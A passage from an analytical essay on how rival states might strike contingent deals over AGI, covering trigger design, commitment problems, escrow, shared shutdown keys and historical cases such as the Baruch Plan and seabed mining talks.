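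Argentina's growth threshold for triggering a payment was about 3.2% for 2013. The government's early estimate was 4.9%, which would have triggered one. Argentina's statistics office then changed the base year, the year whose prices it uses to strip out inflation. In 2014 it reported 2013 growth of 3.0%, and Argentina did not pay.

The change may have been made in good faith. The International Monetary Fund had censured Argentina in 2013 over the quality of its inflation and output figures, so the government had a good reason to revise them. But the revision also saved the government money, and investors had no independent national accounts to compare with the official ones.

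The securities included a rule for adjusting the threshold if the base year changed, but the two sides disagreed about how to apply it and needed a foreign court to settle the dispute. The High Court in London ruled for the investors in *Palladian Partners v Argentina* (2023) and put the total due on the euro securities at about €1.3 billion. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in 2024, more than ten years after the end of the year in dispute.

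A and B could reduce the danger by choosing a threshold far from ordinary growth rates. If the AGI trigger were world growth of 15% a year, a revision like Argentina's, which moved growth by about two percentage points, would rarely matter. But such a trigger would fire only if AGI caused explosive growth, and probably some time after AGI arrived.

Paying on a sliding scale would also help. Argentina's securities paid nothing if growth fell just short of the threshold, so a small revision to the growth figure could be worth a great deal. In the 80/20 contract, moving AGI's official date from January 2031 to December 2030 would be worth 60 to A. Suppose instead that A received 80 if AGI came in 2027 and 6 less for each later year, down to a minimum of 20 from 2037. If A's average forecast were 2030, it would expect about 62, more than the 60 it demands. Moving the official date by a year would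 be worth only 6.

### Deferred payments in company takeovers

When a buyer and a seller disagree about what a company is worth, they can agree on an earnout, in which the buyer pays part of the price later if the company meets set targets. A confident seller expects to collect the extra money and a sceptical buyer expects to keep it.

*Earnouts* (Cain, Denis and Denis, 2011) studied 990 earnout contracts. Their targets, time periods and sums varied widely, in ways that suggested buyers and sellers were trying to manage both uncertainty about the company's value and each other's incentives. SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents sellers after takeovers, reported in 2023 that earnouts outside the life sciences had paid about 21 cents for every dollar available. Sellers may have been too optimistic, as the theory of side bets predicts. Buyers may also have prevented some companies from meeting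 their targets, but the payout rate alone cannot show how often this happened.

Buyers have the opportunity to avoid triggering the payment because they run the company after the sale. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached certain milestones. Johnson & Johnson was also developing a competing robot. The sellers sued, and in 2024 a Delaware court found that Johnson & Johnson had not made the effort it had promised and awarded them more than $1 billion.

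The same problem would arise in a joint AGI project. If B ran the project under the 80/20 contract, it could gain 60 by delaying success until 2031, perhaps by assigning chips to less promising research. If A ran it, A would have a reason to finish before the deadline and might skip safety tests to do so. An honest arbiter could not prevent this, because AGI really would arrive late or early. The states could reduce the temptation by keeping the stake small and fixing the project's budget and safety tests in advance.

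### Choosing a trigger for states

| Trigger | How a state could influence it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert declaration | Choose sympathetic experts, or withhold evidence | Little in principle, but experts may disagree |
| Benchmark score | Train for the test, or hold back the best model | Abilities that the tests do not cover |
| Perplexity | Train on the test text, or hold back the best model | Much of what models learn by reinforcement |
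| Revenue | Delay sales, or use the system without charging | Military gains and free use |
| Economic growth | Revise official statistics | Gains that come slowly or that statistics miss |
| Calendar date | Not at all | Whether AGI has arrived |

Calendar dates are the safest trigger but the least informative. A and B agree on when 2030 will end, so a payment due on that date is not a bet on AGI. It can still serve as a buyout, within the limits described earlier.

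Revenue is probably the best measure for a bet on economic gains. Outside auditors can check a joint project's accounts, and companies have long experience of sharing revenue. A revenue target with a deadline can also replace a bet on when AGI arrives. If A saw a 70% chance that the project would earn a certain sum by 2032 and B saw a 20% chance, a stake of 20 would be enough to bring their combined expectations to 110. The states would have to agree on how to count military and other government use, since unpaid use would not show up as revenue. They would also have to wait for the money to come in, which might be years after the first AGI.

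States that care mainly about military power may have no good alternative to an expert panel. The two states could appoint equal numbers of members, who could then choose the rest. Before the states sign, the panel could practise by judging existing systems, which would reveal whether both states understood the definition the same way. The panel would need access to both states' best models. Either state should be able to request a ruling on its own, so that the other could not prevent one by staying silent.

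A fixed end date would limit the damage if the panel deadlocked. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's research methods after 2030 even if nobody had declared AGI, so the value of an early declaration would have shrunk as that date approached. With a sliding scale and a final date, A and B would have much less to gain from pressuring the panel. But A would receive less than under the 80/20 contract if AGI came in 2030, and B would receive less if it came in the early 2030s.

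## Whether the state that gets AGI would pay

Suppose A hosts the joint project under the 80/20 contract. If AGI arrives by the end of 2030, A owes B 20 of the 100. But B can foresee before it signs that A may by then have an economy and an army that B cannot match, and that no court could make A hand anything over.

This is a commitment problem, and it can prevent a deal even if the two states agree about the odds, the size of the gains and the date. Sharing evidence or writing a better trigger does not solve it.

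### Why a rising state's promises are weak

Fearon shows how a commitment problem can cause a war between two states that understand each other perfectly. Suppose one of them is about to become stronger. It would like to promise to keep its demands modest so that the other does not attack now, but both states know that it will gain by demanding more once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore attack first, even if it expects only a much worse peace later and not an invasion.

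One of Fearon's examples is the Winter War of 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands that he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more, and a destructive war followed. B would be in a position similar to Finland's if asked to contribute chips and researchers to a project on A's territory, because the contribution itself would make A stronger. Fearon doubts that such fears often cause wars by themselves. He thinks German fear of a rising Russia combined with other causes to make war more likely in 1914.

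Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how fast power must shift for bargaining to fail. Two states are dividing a stream of benefits. At any time, either can use force to lock in a share for good, though this destroys part of the total. If M is the value that a state could lock in, and A is the rising state, bargaining fails when

δ × M_A(next year) − M_A(now) > total value − [M_A(now) + M_B(now)]

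The left-hand side measures how much A's power grows in a year, and the right-hand side is what the two states save by not fighting.

Suppose AI yields benefits of 5 a year, worth 100 in total when δ is 0.95, and fighting destroys a tenth of this. Today each state has an even chance of winning, so each could expect 45 from fighting. Next year A will have AGI and a 95% chance of winning, so it could expect 85.5. A can offer B all of this year's 5, but after that B can count only on the 14.5 that A could not gain by force, which is worth about 14 today. The offer is worth about 19 in total, so B would do better by fighting now, when it could expect 45.

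If A's chance of winning rose only to 64%, a deal would barely be possible. Slower change would also help. If the chance rose from 50% to 95% in equal steps over nine years, A could give B the entire 5 each year until the shift was complete. B would then expect about 46, slightly more than it could get by fighting at the start. Promises between states are therefore most fragile if AGI shifts the balance of power suddenly.

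Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes such a case, which Forethought calls speculative. The first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate 99% of the economy, raise an army and disarm every other power without bloodshed. It could then decide for itself whether to give power back. If secure nuclear forces would still deter a state with AGI, as Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, B's nuclear weapons would protect it from conquest. They would be much less useful for collecting a debt, since a threat to use them over a missed payment would hardly be credible.

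### Default in the 80/20 contract

If B distrusts only A's promise about early AGI, the 80/20 contract keeps most of its value to B. B thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, so the 20 that A would owe it then adds only 4 to B's expected payoff. The rest comes from the 80 that B would receive if AGI came later.

| What B believes | What B expects |
|---|---|
| Both promises are good | 4 + 64 = 68 |
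| A will never pay if AGI comes by 2030 | 0 + 64 = 64 |
| Each promise has a 50% chance of being good | 2 + 32 = 34 |
| A will never pay if AGI comes later | 4 + 0 = 4 |

B demands at least 50, so it would still sign in the second case but not in the third or fourth. Even if B assumed it would never get the early payment, it would sign if it were at least 78% confident of getting the later one. Each state cares most about enforcement in the outcome it thinks likely.

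This is a reason to avoid a small stake, which earlier sections favoured for other reasons. The contract with a stake of 20 is worth 51 to B. If B expects A to default on the 35 due in the early case, the contract's value to B falls to 44, and B refuses it. A state that doubts it would be paid in the early case should give up that payment in exchange for a larger one in the late case.

If AGI arrives in 2034, however, B's 80 will come from gains that don't exist until then, and A will be just as powerful as it would have been in 2030. To be safe, B has to receive its money before anyone has AGI.

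### Escrow and payment in advance

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds money until an agreed event decides who gets it. Suppose A offers to put cash in escrow with a neutral country, and in return B stays out of the race and A keeps the whole prize. If nobody has AGI at the end of 2030, B gets the cash. Otherwise, it goes back to A.

B thinks it has an 80% chance of collecting the deposit, so a deposit of 62.5 is worth the 50 it demands. A thinks it has only a 20% chance of losing the deposit, so it expects to lose 12.5 on average and end up with 87.5. With the same odds of winning the race, a fixed buyout failed because B wanted 50 and A would pay no more than 40. Making the payment depend on the date makes a buyout possible again, and the deal does not depend on a promise from a state that has AGI. If A gets AGI early, the deposit returns to it anyway, so A has nothing to seize.

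Raising 62.5 in cash would be hard because the AGI revenue that could fund it does not exist yet. B could also take the money and start racing again. Stafford and Trager (2022) make this objection in *The IAEA Solution* to any lump sum that a leading state pays a lagging one to stay out of a race.

Yearly payments reduce both problems. As in an earlier example, suppose A puts the chance of AGI each year at 25% and B puts it at 5%. A pays B at the end of every year in which nobody has AGI and B has stayed out of the race. At a 5% discount rate, each unit of yearly payment is worth 9.5 to B and costs A only 2.5, because B expects the payments to last much longer than A does. A payment of 6 a year is worth 57 to B and costs A 15. Any yearly payment between about 5.3 and 16 would satisfy both. If AGI never came, A would eventually pay out more than the prize was worth, so it would probably insist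 on an end date for the payments.

Stafford and Trager also identify a weakness in regular payments. While B stays out, it falls further behind, and its threat to resume racing weakens. Eventually A can stop paying without risking a race it might lose. B foresees this and plans to quit before then. A foresees B's plan and has reason to stop paying even earlier, and this reasoning may repeat until no deal is left. In their model, regular payments can still work in some cases, for instance when discoveries are rare and the gap grows slowly. A could reassure B by depositing several years of payments ahead, but a larger deposit would again make it hard for A to raise the cash.

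An advance payment with no conditions would be the safest for B. But money can buy chips, so A might be financing a rival.

### What money would be worth after AGI

Even a state that trusted the other to pay might not want money after AGI. If AGI made everyone much richer, an extra dollar would matter less, and if it killed everyone, a dollar would be worthless. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that expecting either outcome should therefore raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be rich or dead soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. A textbook formula shows the size of the effect:

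r = ρ + x + γg

r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's ordinary impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, x is zero and γ is 1, growth of 3% a year implies an interest rate of 4%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

Halperin and colleagues noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low at the time, and concluded that either AGI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. But low rates are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because investors who expect it soon have little reason to bet on it if the winnings would come when money is worth least to them. If long-term rates stay low, a government that expects AGI soon can borrow cheaply from people who do not. A could finance its payments to B this way.

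*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) adds a reason to hold on to wealth. In its model, people's wealth when the technology arrives determines how much AI labour they control. Everyone therefore saves more and interest rates rise, but nobody ends up with a larger share. The same motive could make A reluctant to part with cash and lead B to prefer a share in the technology to a fixed sum.

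People who bet about AI have already faced this problem. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity, that it would not do so before 2030. Caplan (2017) paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humans are still on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the person who expects the world to survive pays first so that the other can enjoy the money while there is time. He later paid a second opponent $250 on the same terms. The repayments are due only if humans survive, in which case money and courts presumably still work.

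*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a more recent bet, in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. At those odds, the bet looks good to anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20%. But if a dollar would be worth only half as much after explosive growth, the chance has to be above a third. Someone whose estimate falls between those two figures may therefore turn down a bet that seems to fit their forecast.

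A and B can arrange a side bet as Caplan did. B pays A 10 now, and A repays 20 if nobody has AGI by the end of 2030. Ignoring ordinary interest, each state expects to gain 6 from the bet. Combined with a plain 55/45 split of the prize, this gives A an expected 61 and B an expected 51, the same as under the contract with a stake of 20. A gets its winnings while it can still use them, and it owes B only if it has no AGI that would let it refuse to pay.

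The states should therefore pay in advance anything one would owe the other if AGI arrived, and leave until later anything owed if it did not. B, the sceptic, would then pay first in a bet on the date, and A would pay first for B's share of the gains. The side bet above does not protect B's 45% share, which A would still have to hand over after getting AGI. If B doubted even slightly that A would do so, B would do better to exchange the share for the yearly payments.

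### Shares instead of promises

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed a promise of this kind for companies in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company that signed the clause would have to donate part of its profits if they reached an extreme level, such as 1% of world output, or more than $1 trillion today. In their version, the company would never owe more than half of each additional dollar of profit. Signing costs little today because such profits are unlikely. The cost rises as a windfall becomes more likely, so they want companies to sign early.

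O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with large obligations under the clause would be one of the most powerful actors in the world. It might defeat every legal challenge, find loopholes, or bribe or threaten judges. They suggest safeguards such as choosing courts with wide reach and giving the recipients an ownership stake in the company.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post by a law student, argues that breaking the promise might be profitable even if the courts stayed honest. A developer about to earn a windfall can pay what it owes, or default and risk a court ordering it to pay the same amount plus legal fees. Default is cheaper unless the developer is almost certain to lose. English courts ignore losses that they consider "remote speculation", and a sceptical judge might treat AGI profits that way until they appeared. The developer could also sell its technology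 to an innocent buyer, and a court would not undo the sale. The post recommends a clause based on shares, because a court is more likely to order a company to hand over unique shares than to enforce a promise of money.

Shares could help states too. If B already owns part of the project, A has to take something away from B to cheat it, whereas A can break a promise by doing nothing. Bostrom (2025) proposes such an arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. One or more companies would develop AGI, and investors around the world, including rival governments, could buy their shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Laws and treaties would protect the shareholders. Bostrom also expects rich and influential people in the host country to defend the property rights that protect their own investments.

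Bostrom describes the proposal as close to the status quo and does not hold it with high conviction. It relies on existing company law, which makes it quick to set up. But the host government would still regulate the company and could restrict exports of its best systems, so a foreign shareholder might collect dividends from technology it was not allowed to use. Bostrom concedes that shares would not at present persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects, and hopes only that shares would make them hurry less.

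Because the shares are tradable, a sceptical state could also sell its stake before AGI arrives. In the earlier example, A valued the prize at 200 and B valued it at 50, so a tenth of the project is worth 20 to A and 5 to B. If investors share A's view, B can sell its tenth for far more than 5 and no longer has to rely on anyone's promise. Investors would pay less if they feared that the host would seize the company. Once B has sold, it has no stake in the project's success and may return to the race.

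### Sharing control of the data centres

Bostrom also suggests spreading data centres across several countries and giving foreign governments a way to shut them down. A group of countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signal to the data centres, which would run only while enough signals kept arriving. The founders could set the required number of signals so that no country could stop the project alone but any two thirds of the group could.

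A shutdown key does not transfer anything to B, but it gives A more to lose by cheating B. If A would lose 30 without the data centres, it should be willing to pay up to 30 to keep them running. In the example based on Powell's condition, shared control would have to reduce what A could lock in after AGI from 85.5 to about 58 before B would accept a deal. A shutdown key may not achieve such a large reduction, because A could copy the model to secret data centres, or use AGI to build new ones or disable the keys. Shared control probably works best in the first months after AGI, while the system still depends on hardware that A cannot quickly replace. A and B could complete any outstanding payments during those months.

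### Sharing discoveries along the way

A rising state can also make its promises credible by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon points to "compensation" in classical European diplomacy, when states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals to gain some too. The AGI equivalent would be to share technology in stages. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists technology sharing among the ways to reassure a rival that might otherwise attack.

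Stafford and Trager model such a deal between a leader and a laggard. Each state decides in every period whether to do research. Research can produce useful discoveries but also cause accidents that hurt both states. Any discovery might produce "transformative AI", which benefits the winner and harms the loser. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either cheats, both go back to racing.

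Unlike cash, shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to be dangerous, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing. The laggard gets technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's accidents. But if the laggard would otherwise race no matter how far behind it was, the deal works only when the gap is the right size. In one example, the deal works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. When it is one behind, it prefers to race, and when it is three or more behind, the leader no longer thinks the threat justifies sharing. Higher stakes can make the deal easier to sustain, because the leader becomes willing to share even when it is further ahead.

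The deal can hold even when one side cannot verify what the other is doing. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret but may choose not to if transformative AI is many discoveries away or accidents would do serious harm. In another, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over discoveries one at a time on a fixed schedule. This sometimes fails because a leader that is unlucky in its research may run out of discoveries to share and look as if it is cheating. Stafford and Trager do not test a case in which neither side can see what the other is doing.

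They compare the deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. But some studies they cite find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. Shared AI discoveries could likewise help B restart its programme from a better position.

In the model, the leader keeps the final discovery, and the game ends when the leader gets transformative AI. The laggard therefore never depends on a promise about what happens afterwards. It accepts losing the race in return for the discoveries it receives before then, much as B does under the yearly payments. Stafford and Trager assume that both states agree on how close the breakthrough is. If A expects it sooner than B does, A should expect to share few discoveries and B to receive many, which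 would probably make the deal more attractive to both.

### Disagreement about whether promises will hold

A and B may also disagree about whether A would pay. Suppose A promises to pay B 20 if AGI comes by the end of 2030. A thinks there is a 90% chance that it would keep this promise, while B puts the chance at 40%. A then expects the promise to cost it 0.8 × 0.9 × 20 = 14.4, but B values it at only 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 = 1.6. Both would gain if A replaced the promise with a cash payment of, say, 5 on the day they signed.

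Disagreement could also make a deal easier to sign. If B expects AGI to be only moderately powerful, it has reason to think that treaties will survive AGI, because the winner will still need trading partners. B might therefore accept an unsecured promise from A, even though A expects AGI to be overwhelming and privately considers the promise unenforceable. This would leave B badly exposed if A's view of AGI was correct. B can look for clues in how A justifies its programme at home. If A's government tells its citizens that AGI will let it dictate terms to everyone else, B has good reason to ask for payment in advance.

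## Two earlier negotiations over technologies of disputed value and date

Governments have bargained over other technologies while disagreeing about their value or timing, though no two have yet bargained over AGI as A and B do. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed international control of atomic energy. At the time, the earliest and latest American forecasts for the first Soviet bomb were almost two decades apart. From 1973 about 150 countries negotiated rules for mining the deep ocean floor, and some hoped the mining would pay for development in the poorest countries.

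### When the Soviet Union would have a bomb

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs. How much it would lose by giving them up depended on how long its monopoly would otherwise last, and its experts disagreed about that.

| Who | When | Forecast | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science | September 1944 | A lead of three or four years at most | By 1948 or 1949 |
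| Industrialists from the bomb project | Mid-1945 | A lead of three to ten years | 1948 to 1955 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, more likely 20 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| American intelligence | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1950 to 1953 |

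The first two forecasts come from Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* and the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, and the last comes from a history published by the CIA. The historian Michael Gordin collects the physicists' estimates and many others in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, which surprised even people whose forecasts had been nearly right.

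Groves was less certain than his figure suggests. He gave three different ranges in three months, and for the longest he assumed that the Soviet Union would work in complete secrecy. He thought a country could build a bomb in five to seven years with a great deal of American, British and Swiss help. When the chairman of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) asked whether he was guessing, Groves agreed that he was, but added that it might take 40 or 50 years.

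Groves had reasons for his guess. According to War on the Rocks, an executive at Union Carbide had told him that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build one type of uranium plant without American knowledge. Groves also knew, unlike most forecasters, that he controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. But uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once countries looked for it, and Stalin was willing to sacrifice the rest of the economy to build the bomb.

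Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer forecasts, and that shorter forecasts were more accurate. This casts doubt on the idea that rivals can correct their optimism by pooling private evidence. Groves's evidence was genuine, yet showing it to the physicists might have made their forecasts worse. Forecasters' interests may also have mattered. The Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it to take a long time.

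Forecasters also didn't make clear which event they were predicting. Some meant the first test and others a usable stockpile, and many kept predicting "five years" as the years passed.

Suppose a monopoly is worth 5 a year to the country that has it, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Four years of monopoly are then worth about 19, and twenty years about 64. An official who believed Groves's estimate of twenty years would want more than three times as much in return for giving up the monopoly as one who believed Bush and Conant's estimate of four. A Soviet government that expected to break the monopoly in four years would offer nothing for the other sixteen.

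### Who would disarm, and when

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented the American plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech. An international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that might endanger world security, and would inspect and license the rest. One of its first tasks would be to survey all the world's uranium and thorium. Countries would also agree on punishments for breaking the rules, and no great power could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would wait until this system was in "effective operation" before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its know-how.

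The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that the plan made them reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this option a "hidden U.S. veto".

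Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand). Measures to check compliance would follow, and the veto would stay. In July, Gromyko argued that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to another report, *Atomic Energy Control* (Papers Past).

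Each government wanted the other to take the irreversible step first, which is a commitment problem. Neither changed its position much over the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On 31 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan effectively ended there, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

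The American concessions did depend on a later event, the start of effective control, but Baruch named no neutral judge in his speech to decide when this had happened. Nothing in either plan depended on when the Soviet Union would get a bomb. A side bet on that date would have been easy to settle, since an atomic explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. But a bet that paid the Soviet Union for an early test would have rewarded it for building a bomb. The United States could instead have paid it for every year without a test. Groves would presumably have considered this a waste of money, because he expected about twenty years without a test anyway.

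### Whether a better forecast would have helped

Zaidi and Dafoe find that American officials generally made policy in the belief that a Soviet bomb was many years away, so most of them worried too little about an arms race. Officials also overestimated their own arsenal. A war plan of January 1946 was based on 196 atomic bombs, when the United States had about seven.

This resembles the optimism in the bargaining models, but correcting it would probably not have saved the talks. Baruch told the commission only that another country might need "several years". The intelligence forecast of a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 appeared two months before the vote and did not soften American terms. Bush and Conant expected the shortest lead and wanted international control for that reason, but they would still have had to persuade Stalin.

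In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Soviet leaders then shifted a little on inspection. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables from November 1946 in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. Holloway doubts that this means Stalin wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

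Inspection was a serious obstacle even without bad faith. The Americans needed enough access to rule out a secret programme, and Soviet leaders thought such access would endanger them. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined" (several causes were each enough to produce it) and that better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the result.

The Soviet test of 1949 supports them. It settled the argument about when the Soviets would have a bomb, yet the two governments still did not agree on control, and the United States went on to develop the hydrogen bomb. Relations had become much worse since 1946, so the continued disagreement may have had other causes. Still, the belief in a long monopoly seems to explain the Americans' calm acceptance of failure better than it explains the failure itself.

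The United States already had the bomb, so the disagreement was about when the Soviet Union would catch up, which is a different kind of date from the one A and B dispute. Part of the disagreement came from private information, because the Soviets knew how their own programme was going and had spies in the American one. But Americans who knew much the same facts also disagreed with each other.

AGI does not yet exist, and no event as clear as a nuclear test will show that it has arrived. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development, that AI already has great economic value, and that nuclear activity is easier for outsiders to verify. They also see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful, whereas extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. AGI should also be harder to forecast, because Groves and the physicists were predicting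 one country's progress towards a device they had already built. But Groves thought that control of a scarce input would preserve the American lead, and officials who rely on restricting advanced chips are making a similar bet.

### Riches on the ocean floor

In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the deep seabed should belong to all humanity. He estimated that an international agency set up by 1970 could earn about $6 billion a year by 1975, most of it available for poor countries. He assumed that national rights would stop close to the coast. Governments later claimed much wider zones, which contain most of the offshore oil, so the international area's main attraction became manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt.

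For a while commercial mining seemed close. American, European and Japanese companies formed consortia, and in 1978 one of them raised hundreds of tonnes of nodules from the Pacific. Some of the evidence was fake, because the most famous mining ship of the period, Howard Hughes's *Glomar Explorer*, was a CIA cover for an attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. In 1980 Congress passed a law to license American seabed miners but barred commercial production before 1988, which suggests lawmakers thought the industry might be ready by then.

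Delegates disagreed mainly about how large the gains would be and when they would come. Many developing countries hoped for large revenues soon, while countries that mined the same metals on land feared a flood of cheap nickel and cobalt. The mining companies, which had an incentive to play down their prospects, warned that profits would be thin. Nobody doubted that companies from rich countries would start mining first, so delegates had little of the optimism about winning that divides A and B.

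A computer model helped India and the United States narrow their disagreement over mining fees, according to Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. India proposed that companies pay $60 million for each site before they began mining, while the United States proposed no initial fee. Both delegations then consulted the model, which came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It indicated that paying $60 million five years before any revenue would make mining practically impossible, but that companies could afford a smaller initial fee. Both delegations changed their positions. Each had lacked information, and neither had reason to suspect the model of favouring the other.

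### Terms that depended on profits

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the conference adopted in 1982, set the payments in detail. A miner would pay $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year from the start of its contract. Once production began, it could choose between a flat charge on the value of its metals and a lower charge combined with a share of its profits. The share rose with the return on the miner's investment:

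| Part of the profits from mining | Share before the miner recovers its costs | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Return up to 10% | 35% | 40% |
| Return from 10% to 20% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Return above 20% | 50% | 70% |

A mine with a return of 8% would pay 35% of its mining profits at first. One with a return of 30% would pay an average of 42.5% until it recovered its costs, and about 53% afterward. This was a contingent contract, in which the share paid depended on the size of the gains. Countries that expected large profits could look forward to collecting the top rates, while a company that truly expected thin profits had little reason to object to rates it did not expect to pay.

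The production limit was contingent too. For about 25 years, seabed mines could produce no more nickel per year than the growth in annual world demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth after that. If demand was 700,000 tonnes at the start of those five years and grew by 3% a year, the limit in the fifth year of mining would be about 189,000 tonnes. The limit protected producers on land who feared a surge in nickel supply, and anyone who expected little seabed mining could assume that it would never restrict production.

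Another rule avoided the need to agree on a site's value. A company applying for a site had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority, the new body that would run the system, would then choose one part to keep for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. An applicant that divided the area unequally therefore risked being left with the worse part. A and B could perhaps divide data centres this way, but not a single AI model.

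The Convention also required miners to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not find an equivalent on the open market. A conference would review the whole system fifteen years after mining began. If the conference could not agree, three quarters of the members could eventually impose changes on the rest.

In April 1982 the conference adopted the text by 130 votes to 4, with the United States voting against. President Reagan announced in July that his government would not sign. He objected that the seabed rules would deter mining, force companies to transfer technology, give the United States too little say and let others amend the treaty without its consent. He did not list the profit-sharing rates among his objections. The contingent terms may therefore have settled the dispute over money, but the two sides still disagreed about control,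 which no payment schedule could resolve.

### Leaving the numbers for later

The expected seabed mining industry did not develop. Metal prices fell, companies found new deposits on land, and by 1990 few people thought commercial mining was near. That year the UN Secretary-General began informal talks to bring the industrial countries into the Convention. The talks led to the 1994 Agreement, which overrides the disputed parts of the Convention.

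| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Application fee | $500,000 | $250,000 for exploration or mining |
| Annual fee | $1 million from the start of the contract | Due only once production begins; amount to be set later |
| Charges on mining | Fixed rates, as above | To be set later, in line with mining on land |
| Production limit | Tied to nickel demand | None, but limits on subsidies |
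| Technology | Compulsory sale to the Enterprise | Open market or joint ventures |
| The Enterprise | Members help to fund its first mine | Starts later, through joint ventures, without that funding |
| Review conference | Could bind members that disagreed | Dropped |

Most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the Agreement, but the Senate has never voted on the treaty.

Postponement was easier in 1994 than it would have been in 1982 because both sides had come to think the money was distant. The same discounting made State B ask for less in the earlier examples. Developing countries gave up production charges that had so far earned nothing. They lost more by giving up the annual fee, which would have been due whether or not anyone mined. The roughly thirty exploration contracts the Authority has granted would have brought in about $30 million a year, although fewer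 companies and governments might have signed at that price.

The Agreement also has a rule for ending the delay. If a country whose company intends to mine asks for the missing regulations, the Authority's council has two years to adopt them. If it fails, it must still consider the application. Nauru made such a request in 2021 for a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, but the council had not adopted the regulations when the two years ended in July 2023. At its meeting in July 2026, the council delayed the rules again and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

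### Seabed mining in 2026

Commercial mining of the international seabed has still not begun. The Metals Company has applied to the United States, under an American law of 1980, for an exploration licence and a permit to mine in international waters. It expects a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Conservation groups sued in September over the government's handling of the exploration application, saying it kept essential documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). Several other applications are pending. The areas that companies have claimed under American law now rival in size those licensed by the Authority (The Maritime Executive, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas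 Rival ISA Licenses in Size*).

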